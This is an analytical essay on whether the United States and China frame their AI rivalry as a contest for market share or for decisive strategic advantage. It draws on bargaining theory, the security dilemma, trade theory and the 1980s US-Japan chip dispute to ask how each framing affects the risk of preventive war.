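# Market share or decisive advantage: how the United States and China frame their AI rivalry, and what the framing does to strategic stability

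## The two descriptions of the AI race and what strategic stability means

Nearly all the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies are American or Chinese, and both governments regard the technology as a source of wealth and military strength. Since about 2017 American politicians, officials and executives have spoken of a race between the two countries, but they have meant different things by it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) reports that key members of the Biden administration grew concerned that AI able to match people at most mental work might be close, and that the idea spread in Washington that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Donald Trump's second administration still talks of a race, but its AI advisers have mostly described victory as a world that runs on American chips and software.

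The difference between the two descriptions matters because both countries have nuclear weapons. A government that expects to lose its independence may respond very differently from one that expects to lose customers. This suggests that the commercial description is less dangerous, but that depends on the content of each description, what counts as danger, and whether such descriptions affect what governments do.

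### Two framings of one contest

A framing describes what is at stake in a contest, what counts as winning and what losing would mean. In the market-share framing, a country wins the AI contest when most of the world uses its chips, models and applications. These layers, along with the data centres that house the chips, make up the "technology stack". The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said in a 2025 interview that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. In the decisive-advantage framing, a country wins by being first to reach a capability that gives it lasting military or strategic dominance.

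| | Market-share framing | Decisive-advantage framing |
|---|---|---|
| The prize | Most of the world's users and developers | Lasting military or strategic dominance |
| The finish line | None, since customers can always switch | The first AI system powerful enough to confer dominance |
| The measure of success | Share of worldwide use, perhaps counted in tokens (the fragments of text that models process) | Months or years of lead over the rival's best system |
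| What losing means | Less revenue, less say over technical standards, some loss of security | Subordination to the rival, possibly for good |
| How a rival's gain looks | Like a lost sale | Like a step toward one's own defeat |

The two descriptions differ on what losing means, and this difference has the most direct bearing on war. A country that loses customers can win them back with a cheaper model, but it can't recover from permanent subordination. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that once a government thinks losing its sovereignty would be worse than nuclear war, the threat of nuclear retaliation no longer deters it.

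The market-share framing still describes a rivalry. Shares add up to 100%, so Chinese firms can gain share only if other firms lose it, even when everyone's sales are growing. The stakes are lower than in a race for decisive advantage because the losses are small and a competitor can recover them.

Officials also mix the two. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote at length in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, opens with a race for "global dominance" and promises "broad economic and military benefits" to whoever has the largest AI ecosystem. Ecosystem size is a measure of market share, while "dominance" is the language of decisive advantage, so a reader in Beijing could fairly take either message from the passage. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, distinguishes four kinds of race: a race to a benchmark, an arms race of secrecy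 and denial, an innovation race with many winners, and a platform race that the most widely adopted ecosystem wins. The decisive-advantage framing combines the benchmark race with the arms race, and the market-share framing is closest to the platform race.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require it to match the most competent people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. AGI might lead quickly to superintelligence, because AI systems that do AI research could build better AI researchers, which could build better ones in turn. This loop is called an "intelligence explosion". Sceptics answer that even brilliant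 ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. Rendall and colleagues also report that many now expect AGI within a decade, while a few maintain that it has already arrived. This disagreement makes it hard to build a national strategy around reaching AGI.

Some definitions of AGI assume that it brings a strategic advantage. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, say AGI is most commonly defined as the point at which AI matches or outperforms people on most cognitive tasks, "thereby creating crucial strategic advantages" for whoever reaches it first. But that ability would not necessarily bring an advantage. A machine could equal the best human scientists and leave the balance of power roughly unchanged if the rival had one too a few months later.

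The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean a lead, technological or otherwise, large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a state with powerful AI might reassure others, defines it slightly differently, as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. Advocates of racing seldom use the term. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner of "decisive economic and military advantage". An analyst who signs as Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats these phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's. The equivalence seems doubtful because, as Mateusz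 also points out, the United States had military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and did not get its way.

It is also unclear how a state would make its lead last. Arbel and Tokson argue that weapons technology has always spread to other states with the means to build it, and that AI will spread faster. A state could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, wrecking the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. *Winning arms races* points out that a state that had AGI to itself for a year could hack the rival's programmes, seek approval for air strikes on them, share the technology, or just enjoy the economic growth, and that advocates of winning rarely say which they have in mind. The decisive-advantage framing therefore implies some plan for what the winner does to the loser, but the plan usually goes unstated, and the state that might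 lose has every reason to imagine what it is.

### Why chips are at the centre

Training and running AI models takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, which comes mainly from advanced chips. Chris McGuire, interviewed for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, calls the total amount of computing power the key factor in the hardware contest. American firms design their chips at home and have them made largely in Taiwan, while China, cut off by regulation, designs and makes its own. The Hudson Institute cites estimates that American production in 2026 will come to about 6.89 million chips, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's B300, against 62,000 to 160,000 from China's Huawei. Washington uses export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods abroad or require a license for it, to preserve that gap. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chips and chipmaking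 equipment in October 2022. If the race is to AGI, withholding chips slows China down, but if it is for market share, withholding them loses sales and gives Chinese customers a reason to turn to Huawei. Relying on Taiwan for so many chips is also dangerous, because the United States and China are more likely to fight over the island than over anywhere else.

### What strategic stability means

"Strategic stability" has never had one agreed meaning. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, begins with three usages identified by Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense in the New START talks with Russia. In the narrowest, stability means that no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear force (arms race stability). A broader usage means the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the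 broadest means peaceful and harmonious relations in general. Specialists mostly use the narrow sense, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area*. Washington and Moscow also used it in a June 1990 joint statement, which spoke of "removing incentives for a nuclear first strike", a phrase that PIR Center's *Updating the Concept of Strategic Stability* (2023) traces to the START arms reduction talks.

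The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of crisis stability in 1960. If each side's missiles could destroy the other's before launch, each side would do better in a crisis to fire first than to wait to be hit, and each would know that the same was true of the other. Fear of a first strike would then give each side a reason to launch one, even if neither wanted a war. Acton adds that the same fear drives arms races, but more slowly. A state that fears a first strike can fire within minutes, raise its alert level within days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the previous summer's Berlin crisis, which was part of the reason he put missiles in Cuba.

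Acton calls a relationship stable if neither side "has or perceives" an incentive to change its nuclear posture out of fear that the other might strike first. Because perception counts, framing matters to stability, which Cold War analysts often reduced to how hard silos were and how accurate missiles were. If Chinese leaders believed that American AI would soon locate their submarines and mobile launchers, they would have reason to keep their forces ready to launch at short notice, whether or not the AI could do it. Rendall and colleagues make the same point about unjustified first-strike fears in general. The concept also needs a modest extension for AI, since the first strike might target a data centre and the weapons programme that states rush might be AI itself. Strategic stability in this extended sense is a condition in which rival powers, above all nuclear ones, see little to gain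 from striking first or from rushing to build arms.

Diplomats have lately used "strategic stability" far more loosely. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping adopted the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and they renewed it in Washington that September, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reported. Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) reported that Xi explained it at the White House as cooperation first, moderate competition, manageable differences and a promise of peace. That is close to Warner's broadest sense of the term and does not mention warheads. The two governments also meant different things by the phrase. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compared their accounts of the May summit and found that Washington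 promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

Two countries can have strategic stability in the wide sense without having it in the narrow sense, and the reverse. Their governments can sign trade agreements while each side's laboratories make the other's missiles easier to find. Two hostile governments can hide their arsenals well enough that neither has a reason to shoot first. A friendly summit is evidence of stability in the wide sense, but it bears only indirectly on the risk of a first strike.

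### The argument as a chain

The argument that the market-share framing is safer has three links:

1. A framing shapes policy.
2. Policy shapes what the rival believes.
3. Those beliefs change the rival's incentive to attack, to sabotage or to rush.

In the dangerous version of the race, a government believes it is competing for dominance, so it denies its rival chips and funds a crash programme. The rival concludes that it faces permanent subordination, and almost any gamble looks better than waiting. In the calmer version, the government competes for market share and sells abroad as widely as it can. The rival then concludes that it faces a formidable competitor it can live with.

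Officials' use of a framing to defend a policy does not prove that the framing shaped the policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how officials and AI firms invoke a race with China to argue for light regulation, and Transformer traces the same race talk from chip restrictions under Biden to a sharp reversal of policy under Trump. Both findings are equally consistent with the framing driving decisions and with firms and officials using it to justify decisions they wanted for other reasons. Better evidence would be a decision that changed when beliefs about AI changed, despite opposing commercial interests, or a record of what officials said to each other before they decided.

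Evidence of what a rival believes has to come from the rival's own internal assessments, budgets and military planning or, failing those, its public statements. The idea of a costly signal in *Demonstrating Restraint* helps in judging what might change those beliefs. A costly signal is an act that a state with worse intentions would have too much to lose by imitating. By that test, a speech about market share is weak evidence of benign intent, and a shipment of advanced chips is much stronger evidence. Words can still do harm without any policy behind them. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the American AI Action Plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one anecdote, and it concerns careless development more than war.

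The available evidence on whether belief leads to action comes from history, theory and games. Historians and theorists have studied preventive war, in which a state that expects to be much weaker later prefers to fight now. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on years of running a role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising, in which states that had fallen behind often started conflicts to stop an adversary from locking in its hegemony. However, the players did not face real retaliation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity, though they think a visible intelligence explosion might change that. Evidence that belief leads to action would have to show that fear of falling behind can outweigh fear of retaliation.

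A crisis could also start without anyone believing in AGI. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American technology controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage, potentially in the Taiwan Strait. A government that cared only about market share could set this off by using chip bans to protect its firms' lead.

### True, safe and useful

Arguments about the AI race tend to mix up three questions: which framing is true, which is safer if governments believe it, and which leads to better policy. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) was an early attempt to separate some of these questions, assessing the dangers of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race.

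The decisive-advantage framing combines the claim that the first AGI would bring dominance with the claim that the United States and China are racing for that dominance. The first claim depends on the technology and on how the rival could respond, regardless of what people say about it. The second depends partly on what each country believes about the other, so repeating it can make it true. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), holds that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in significant respects remains one. The essays in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) attribute the framing's power less to its accuracy than to its capacity to become self-fulfilling.

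People who agree on a description of the race can still disagree about policy. Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of racing usually present as one: that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that it would be good if the United States had it, that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment, and that racing for it is the best bet even after rivals react. A person can accept the first three and reject the last, because a race may leave both countries worse off than before. A person can also think the market-share framing is less likely to lead to war and still dislike the policies it encourages, for instance if rushing to win customers leaves less time for testing.

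A framing can reduce tension even if it is false. If both governments treat AI as a branch of trade, and superintelligence then gives one of them a decisive lead or escapes its makers' control, the framing will have kept relations calm but left both governments unprepared. Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers' present tendency to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may make preventive war less likely, but may also lead governments to underestimate the danger of AI that nobody controls.

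## Before 2017: theories of when rivalry leads to war

Political scientists and economists worked out most of the ideas behind this argument decades before anyone spoke of an AI race. They asked why states that prefer peace sometimes fight, and why trade calms some rivalries but not others. Much of their answer depends on how badly a state would fare if its rival got ahead.

### The security dilemma

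In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis observed that many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. A neighbour that can't be sure what the state's new weapons are for responds with weapons of its own, and both may end up poorer and no safer.

Jervis's examples include the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. British leaders regarded Germany's new fleet as an offensive weapon. The Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that if it ever beat the British fleet, "the German Army can conquer this country". British leaders thought their own fleet was harmless because no naval victory would bring them nearer to Berlin, but they often overlooked that it could seize German colonies and strangle German trade in any quarrel.

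Jervis uses Rousseau's story of a stag hunt to explain when states can escape the dilemma. The hunters can catch the stag only if everyone stays at his post. Each would rather share the stag than catch a rabbit alone, but a hunter who suspects that another will chase a rabbit has reason to do so first. The more he would suffer if the others left, the more trust he needs to stay. A well-fed hunter can take the chance, but one who will starve without a meal that day goes for the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and thinks well of his companions.

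States differ in the same way. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch disturbances on the Continent calmly because it was an island and could still stop an aggressor after its intentions became clear. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' domestic politics. A country that might lose some sales can afford to wait as Britain did, while one that might lose its independence has Austria's reason to act early.

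Leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which may differ from their real situation. For example, in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". They disagreed even though both camps had the same view of what the weapon could do to a city. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. The American lead brought no lasting dominance, but that doesn't settle what a Soviet lead would have brought.

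A description can also shape a decision by leaving out an option. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared three outcomes: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. On that comparison, Britain should build. It never mentioned a fourth outcome, that neither would build, which would have saved both countries a good deal of money.

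Jervis adds that the security dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking, and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones, so that a state can protect itself without seeming to threaten anyone. The dilemma is worst when a technology favors attack and looks the same whether its owner plans to attack or defend.

### Why rational states would fight at all

The security dilemma explains arms races better than it explains wars. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war destroys lives and wealth, there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it, and each would lose 20 by fighting. Each expects 30 from war, so any division that gives each side more than 30 is better for both. The security dilemma doesn't fully explain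 why they would fail to agree on one.

Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why rational states go to war. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reasons to lie about them. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a better army than the Russians supposed, but it could not prove this without revealing how it meant to fight.

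This answer gives little reason to expect that softer language alone will calm a rival. Fearon added costless announcements to his bargaining model and found that the other state makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war stays the same. If a particular speech brought better treatment, every government would make it. German leaders reasoned this way in July 1914 and dismissed Russian warnings as bluster. In Fearon's account, costly signals can influence a rival, and so can the words of a state with a reputation to protect. Otherwise, a framing matters mainly through its effect on what the government that adopts it does.

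The second answer, which Fearon uses to explain preventive war, is that states can't always bind themselves to keep a bargain. No court enforces treaties between great powers, and a state that grows stronger will want better terms than it accepted when it was weak.

### The arithmetic of preventive war

In a simple example, two states share benefits worth 1 a year, and one state is rising while the other declines. Both value a benefit next year at 0.9 of the same benefit now. With this discount factor, the whole flow of benefits, forever, is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. The winner of a war takes all the benefits from then on. If the declining state fights now, it has a 0.5 chance of winning and loses 2 to the fighting either way, so war now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to it.

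To keep the peace this year, the rising state can give the declining state the entire benefit of 1. Next year the rising state will be stronger and will offer the declining state only just enough to accept. If the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.45, war next year would be worth 0.45 × 10 − 2 = 2.5 to it, so the rising state has to leave it that much. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25 to the declining state, so it waits, because fighting now is worth only 3.

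If the declining state's chance of winning a war falls to 0.05 next year, fighting then would be worth less than nothing to it. The rising state could therefore take everything next year. Peace is then worth at most the 1 that the declining state receives this year, so the declining state attacks now.

| Chance of winning next year | Value of next year's bargain | Most that peace is worth now | Choice, with war now worth 3 |
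|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.5 | 3.25 | Wait |
| 0.42 | 2.2 | 2.98 | Attack |
| 0.30 | 1.0 | 1.90 | Attack |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1.00 | Attack |

Fearon's general condition for war is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where δ is the discount factor, c is the declining state's cost of war, and p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and next year. With p₂ at 0.55, the left side is −0.005 and the right side is 0.02, so there is peace. With p₂ at 0.95, the left side rises to 0.355, which exceeds 0.02, so there is war. The formula assumes that next year's bargain still leaves the declining state something. If it would get nothing, the declining state compares war now with a single year's benefit.

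The declining state in this example attacks, Fearon writes, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. It need not expect an attack, and it does not misjudge its rival, since both states know the odds and neither is especially greedy. The rising state would willingly promise to stay generous, but the declining state would not believe it.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.05 by 0.05 a year, it ends up just as weak, but attacking is never better than waiting. Each year, the rising state can offer enough to make up for the small loss of bargaining power the declining state will suffer the next year. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power make bargaining fail in several seemingly different causes of war: preventive attacks, attacks to exploit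 the advantage of striking first, and fights over territory that would make its owner stronger.

The market-share argument depends on shifts in power being small, or at least slow. Losing a tenth of its chip exports hardly changes a country's chance of winning a war next year. In the decisive-advantage framing, the country that falls behind faces a large and sudden drop in that chance. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence.

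A high enough cost can still prevent war. In the 0.05 case, the declining state attacks only if war costs it less than 4, because a war that costs more is worth less than the one good year that peace offers. Below that point, the cost has little effect. Raising it from 2 to 3 moves the threshold for war only from about 0.42 to 0.41, because the rising state will exploit the same fear of war next year. Powell instead measures the cost as the fraction of the disputed benefits that fighting destroys. If states are very patient and war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the chance of winning has to shift by more than a quarter before war breaks out. If war would destroy half or more, as a nuclear war surely would, no shift is large enough.

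So far, losing has been worth zero, but a government might consider subordination much worse than that. Suppose subordination counts as a loss of 10, whether it comes from defeat now or from the rival's dominance next year. War is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, minus the damage from fighting, and peace is worth 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. The declining state will now accept up to 8 in damage from a war, twice as much as before. This illustrates the Lowy Institute's point about deterrence, and it holds even if nobody revises the military odds.

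It also matters what the declining state expects the stronger one to do with its strength. Fearon lets the rising state dictate terms. Powell asks only what each side could secure by fighting, and war becomes unavoidable when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)],

where B is the value of everything in dispute, and M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and the declining state could get from war. Return to the 0.05 case and let war cost each side 2. The rising state could get 3 from war now and 7.5 next year, so the left side is 0.9 × 7.5 − 3 = 3.75. The right side is 10 − 6 = 4, and peace is possible. The rising state could settle for 7.5 next year and leave its rival 2.5, which makes peace worth 3.25 again. The same shift in power leads to war if the declining state expects the winner to take everything, and need not do so if it expects the winner to stop there.

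A rising state may also be able to give away some of its new strength. Fearon sees this in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army, and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. But the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon concludes only that fear of decline made them more willing to risk war. Jack Levy argues that such fears rarely cause a war by themselves.

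The early Cold War is a harder case for the theory, because the United States expected to lose its large nuclear lead over the Soviet Union but did not start a preventive war. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship, and that the country might have to consider starting a war at a time of its choosing. Powell uses the letter to show that leaders weigh the expense of permanent deterrence against the expense of removing the threat.

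### When a rival's gain is a threat

Commercial rivals also watch each other's gains, and political scientists argued through the late 1980s and early 1990s about how much this prevents cooperation. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco argued that liberal theorists had underestimated the problem. In his account, a state considers both how much it will gain from a deal and whether its partner will gain more, because the partner may later become an enemy. In a passage quoted by Lieshout, Grieco concludes that a state will reject an arrangement that favours its partner even if the state itself would make "large absolute gains".

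Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this fear blocks cooperation mainly when there are only two states and both care strongly about their relative position. When there are many states, one that refuses every uneven bargain falls behind those that accept them. His argument gives less reason to expect cooperation between the United States and China on AI than between most pairs of countries, because few other countries are near the front in AI.

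Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face. Earlier writers had mostly treated it as a preference that some states had and others lacked. The states in Powell's model care only about their own welfare. But if fighting would do so little damage that war is a real option, a state that gains more from trade can spend the surplus on arms and later seize what the other has, so cooperation breaks down. If war would be too damaging to be worth fighting, the two can trade even when one gains more.

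Powell argues that a rival's gain matters most when the rival can turn it into military force. A country that sells more films than its neighbour gets richer and could in principle spend the money on tanks, but the link to military power is indirect. The link is more direct for chips, because the same factories and engineers serve civilian and military customers. The market-share framing would therefore calm a rivalry only to the extent that both governments believed commercial success brought little military advantage.

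*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point (2024)* argues that the debate over absolute and relative gains is badly posed. Its example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed. Both countries may have benefited from the goodwill that followed, but on the border itself China kept what it held and India got less than it wanted. When two sides divide something fixed, one side's gain is always the other's loss. The same is true of market share, though not of the money to be made in the market.

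### Trade that a state expects to lose

Liberals have long argued that countries with much to lose from a break in trade avoid war with each other. Realists answer that dependence makes a country vulnerable and so more likely to fight for control of what it needs. Dale Copeland tried to reconcile the two views in a 1996 article and a 2015 book, both called *Economic Interdependence and War*. Copeland argues that the risk of war depends on how much trade a dependent state expects in the future. Such a state has a reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue, but a reason to attack while it still can if it expects a rival to cut the trade off.

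Japan in 1941 fits this well. It bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. Washington restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal in 1940. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, it froze Japan's assets, and the freeze soon became an oil embargo. The Japanese navy had fuel for perhaps two years. Japan's leaders could give up their conquests in China, let their fleet run out of fuel, or seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and fight the United States. They attacked Pearl Harbor in December, although many of them doubted that Japan could win a long war.

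The embargo used trade to cause the kind of sudden drop described in the preventive-war example. Japan used up oil each month it waited, while American factories were building more ships than it could match. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and Washington imposed the embargo to stop it from going further, so the war was not the result of a trade dispute. Jervis also lists securing wartime supplies among the motives for Japan's earlier drive into China and Southeast Asia, so fear of dependence had been shaping its policy well before the oil stopped.

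Copeland's theory supports one version of the market-share argument and undercuts another. If a government pursues share by selling as widely as it can, foreign buyers have reason to expect that supplies will continue. But withholding a product to protect its firms' lead gives buyers reason to expect a cutoff and to consider how long their reserves will last.

### Profits that one country wins from another

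In standard trade theory, both sides gain from trade, and a government that subsidises its exports mostly gives money away to foreigners. James Brander and Barbara Spencer found an exception in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (1985). Some industries have room for only a few firms, which earn more than ordinary profits. By subsidising exports in such an industry, a government may be able to win some of those profits for its own country.

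In a simple example, two firms in different countries sell the same product to a third country. Production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus the number of units they sell in total. Without subsidies, each firm sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16. If one government pays its firm 3 for each unit sold, that firm expands to 6 units, its rival cuts back to 3, and the price falls to 3. The subsidising country earns 18 after paying for the subsidy, and the other country's profit drops to 9.

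If the second government answers with the same subsidy, each firm sells 5 units at a price of 2 and each country is left with 10. Both countries would have done better if neither had subsidized, but each does better with a subsidy whatever the other does. The result resembles a small arms race, except that customers in the third country benefit. They get more of the product at half the price, and their gain is larger than the exporters' loss. Each exporting country still makes a profit of 10, so neither has a reason to attack the other.

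The result depends on how the firms compete. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that if firms set prices instead of quantities, the best policy is usually an export tax. A government would therefore need to know a lot about an industry to be sure that a subsidy would help. Officials who believe their country is fighting for a limited pool of profits may still act as if they had that knowledge.

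Paul Krugman, who had helped to develop this branch of economics, came to think that politicians had taken the idea much too far. In *Competitiveness* (1994) he attacked the popular comparison, used by President Clinton, between a country and a big corporation competing in the world market. Unlike a corporation, he argued, a country does not go out of business if it can't sell its products. Coca-Cola sells almost nothing to Pepsi's workers, so Pepsi's success is mostly Coca-Cola's loss. But the United States and Japan were each other's customers and suppliers, so Japanese growth gave Americans a bigger market and cheaper goods. Living standards in a large economy depended overwhelmingly on its own productivity and hardly at all on how it ranked against others.

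Krugman worried that leaders who believed in a contest between nations would waste money on favoured industries and drift into trade wars. His argument implies that the market-share framing exaggerates what a country loses when foreign firms win customers, and that governments therefore have a reason to stay calm about losing them. He conceded that countries do compete for status and power, and that a faster-growing rival will rise in rank even if it makes nobody poorer. This leaves open the case that worries governments, in which the industry at stake also supplies the armed forces.

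### The chip dispute between the United States and Japan

In the mid-1980s Japanese companies such as NEC, Hitachi and Toshiba took most of the world market for DRAMs, the memory chips that computers use for working storage. Intel stopped making them in 1985. American chipmakers accused the Japanese companies of selling below cost and Japan of keeping foreign firms out of its market, and in September 1986 the two governments signed an agreement covering both complaints. A side letter recorded the expectation that foreign firms would win about 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years. The Reagan administration decided that Japan was not honoring the agreement, and in April 1987 it put 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers, television sets and power tools.

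American officials soon came to see this trade quarrel as a security problem too. Advisers to the Pentagon warned in 1987 that American weapons would come to depend on foreign chips. Fujitsu dropped its plan to buy the California chipmaker Fairchild after cabinet members objected, and the Pentagon agreed to pay about half the cost of Sematech, a research consortium of American chip companies. In Japan, the politician Shintaro Ishihara suggested in *The Japan That Can Say No* (1989) that his country could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States.

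The dispute never brought Japan and the United States close to war, and American firms recovered their lost market share, leading the world in chip sales again by 1993. But the two countries were allies. Japan hosted American troops and relied on American nuclear protection, and neither government thought the other might attack. In the terms of Powell's 1991 model, force was not an option, so an uneven gain could not become a military threat. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that commercial rivalry would stay peaceful between two nuclear powers that plan for war against each other. It is better evidence that governments can come to describe a contest over market share as a matter of security, since this happened within about two years even between allies.

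### The Wall Street Game

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross tested whether a name alone can change how people treat each other. They had pairs of people play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. They told some players it was the "Wall Street Game" and others it was the "Community Game", but the rules and payoffs were identical.

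In the experiment with Stanford students, roughly 70% cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, but only about a third did in the Wall Street Game. The gap persisted in later rounds. Liberman and colleagues ran a second experiment in Hebrew with Israeli pilots, using names that also suggested a community or a stock market, and the name again made a large difference. People who knew the players tried to predict who would cooperate, but they could not tell who would, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the name.

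In *Social Framing Effects* (2012), Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and colleagues examined why the name matters. They found the same kind of gap, but it vanished when only one of the two players controlled his own move or when the players moved one after the other. This suggests that the name changes what players expect each other to do rather than making them kinder, and people who expect cooperation are more willing to offer it.

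That mechanism resembles the one in Jervis's example of the hunters, which makes the experiment relevant to rival states, but governments are very different from the students who took part. The students risked small sums, decided alone and had only moments to think. A government has ministries, intelligence agencies and years of records on how its rival behaves, and its officials disagree about which game they are in. The payoffs in the laboratory were fixed, while the two AI framings differ largely over what the payoffs are. The most important difference is that a neutral experimenter announced the game's name to both players at once, whereas Beijing hears Washington's name for the contest from an opponent and has Fearon's reasons to discount it.

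The experiment also compared a commercial label, "Wall Street," with a communal one, "Community," rather than with a label suggesting war. The commercial label reduced cooperation, so it isn't clear that a government that wanted its rival to expect cooperation would choose to talk about markets. Both AI framings describe a competition, and "Wall Street" resembles the market-share framing more closely than "Community" resembles anything the two governments have said about AI chips.

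## 2017 to 2024: how AI came to be seen as a race for a decisive lead

American officials gave AI more strategic importance between 2017 and 2024, though they never deliberately chose between the two framings. In 2017 they mentioned AI in a list of useful technologies. By late 2024 they were calling a lead in it vital to national security, and a commission that advises Congress wanted a crash programme to reach AGI. Most official documents never went as far as that commission, but commentators tend to overlook this when they quote them all together as evidence of "the AI race".

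### From one technology among many to a competition

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017), published under the first Trump administration, says very little about AI. It lists AI last among eight emerging technologies "critical to economic growth and security", after advanced computing, and adds a sentence about how fast the field was moving. The list appears in the chapter on prosperity, which promises American "dominance" in energy, not in AI.

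The strategy also makes an argument that advocates of racing later relied on. The White House wrote that competition "does not always mean hostility" and that an America that competes successfully is the best way to prevent conflict, because weakness invites challenge and strength deters war. On this view, an American lead is itself a source of stability, much as British leaders before 1914 thought their fleet was.

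In July 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. American writers quoted both for years afterwards. In January 2018 C4ISRNET's *Alexa, how does the US lead in military AI* reported that AI had "officially become a national priority" in the United States, though it was unclear what the administration meant to do about it. The National Defense Strategy, due later that month, looked likely to mention AI, which Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, welcomed.

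Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. It reported in March 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition" that is intensifying the rivalry with China. They called China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications, and took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade.

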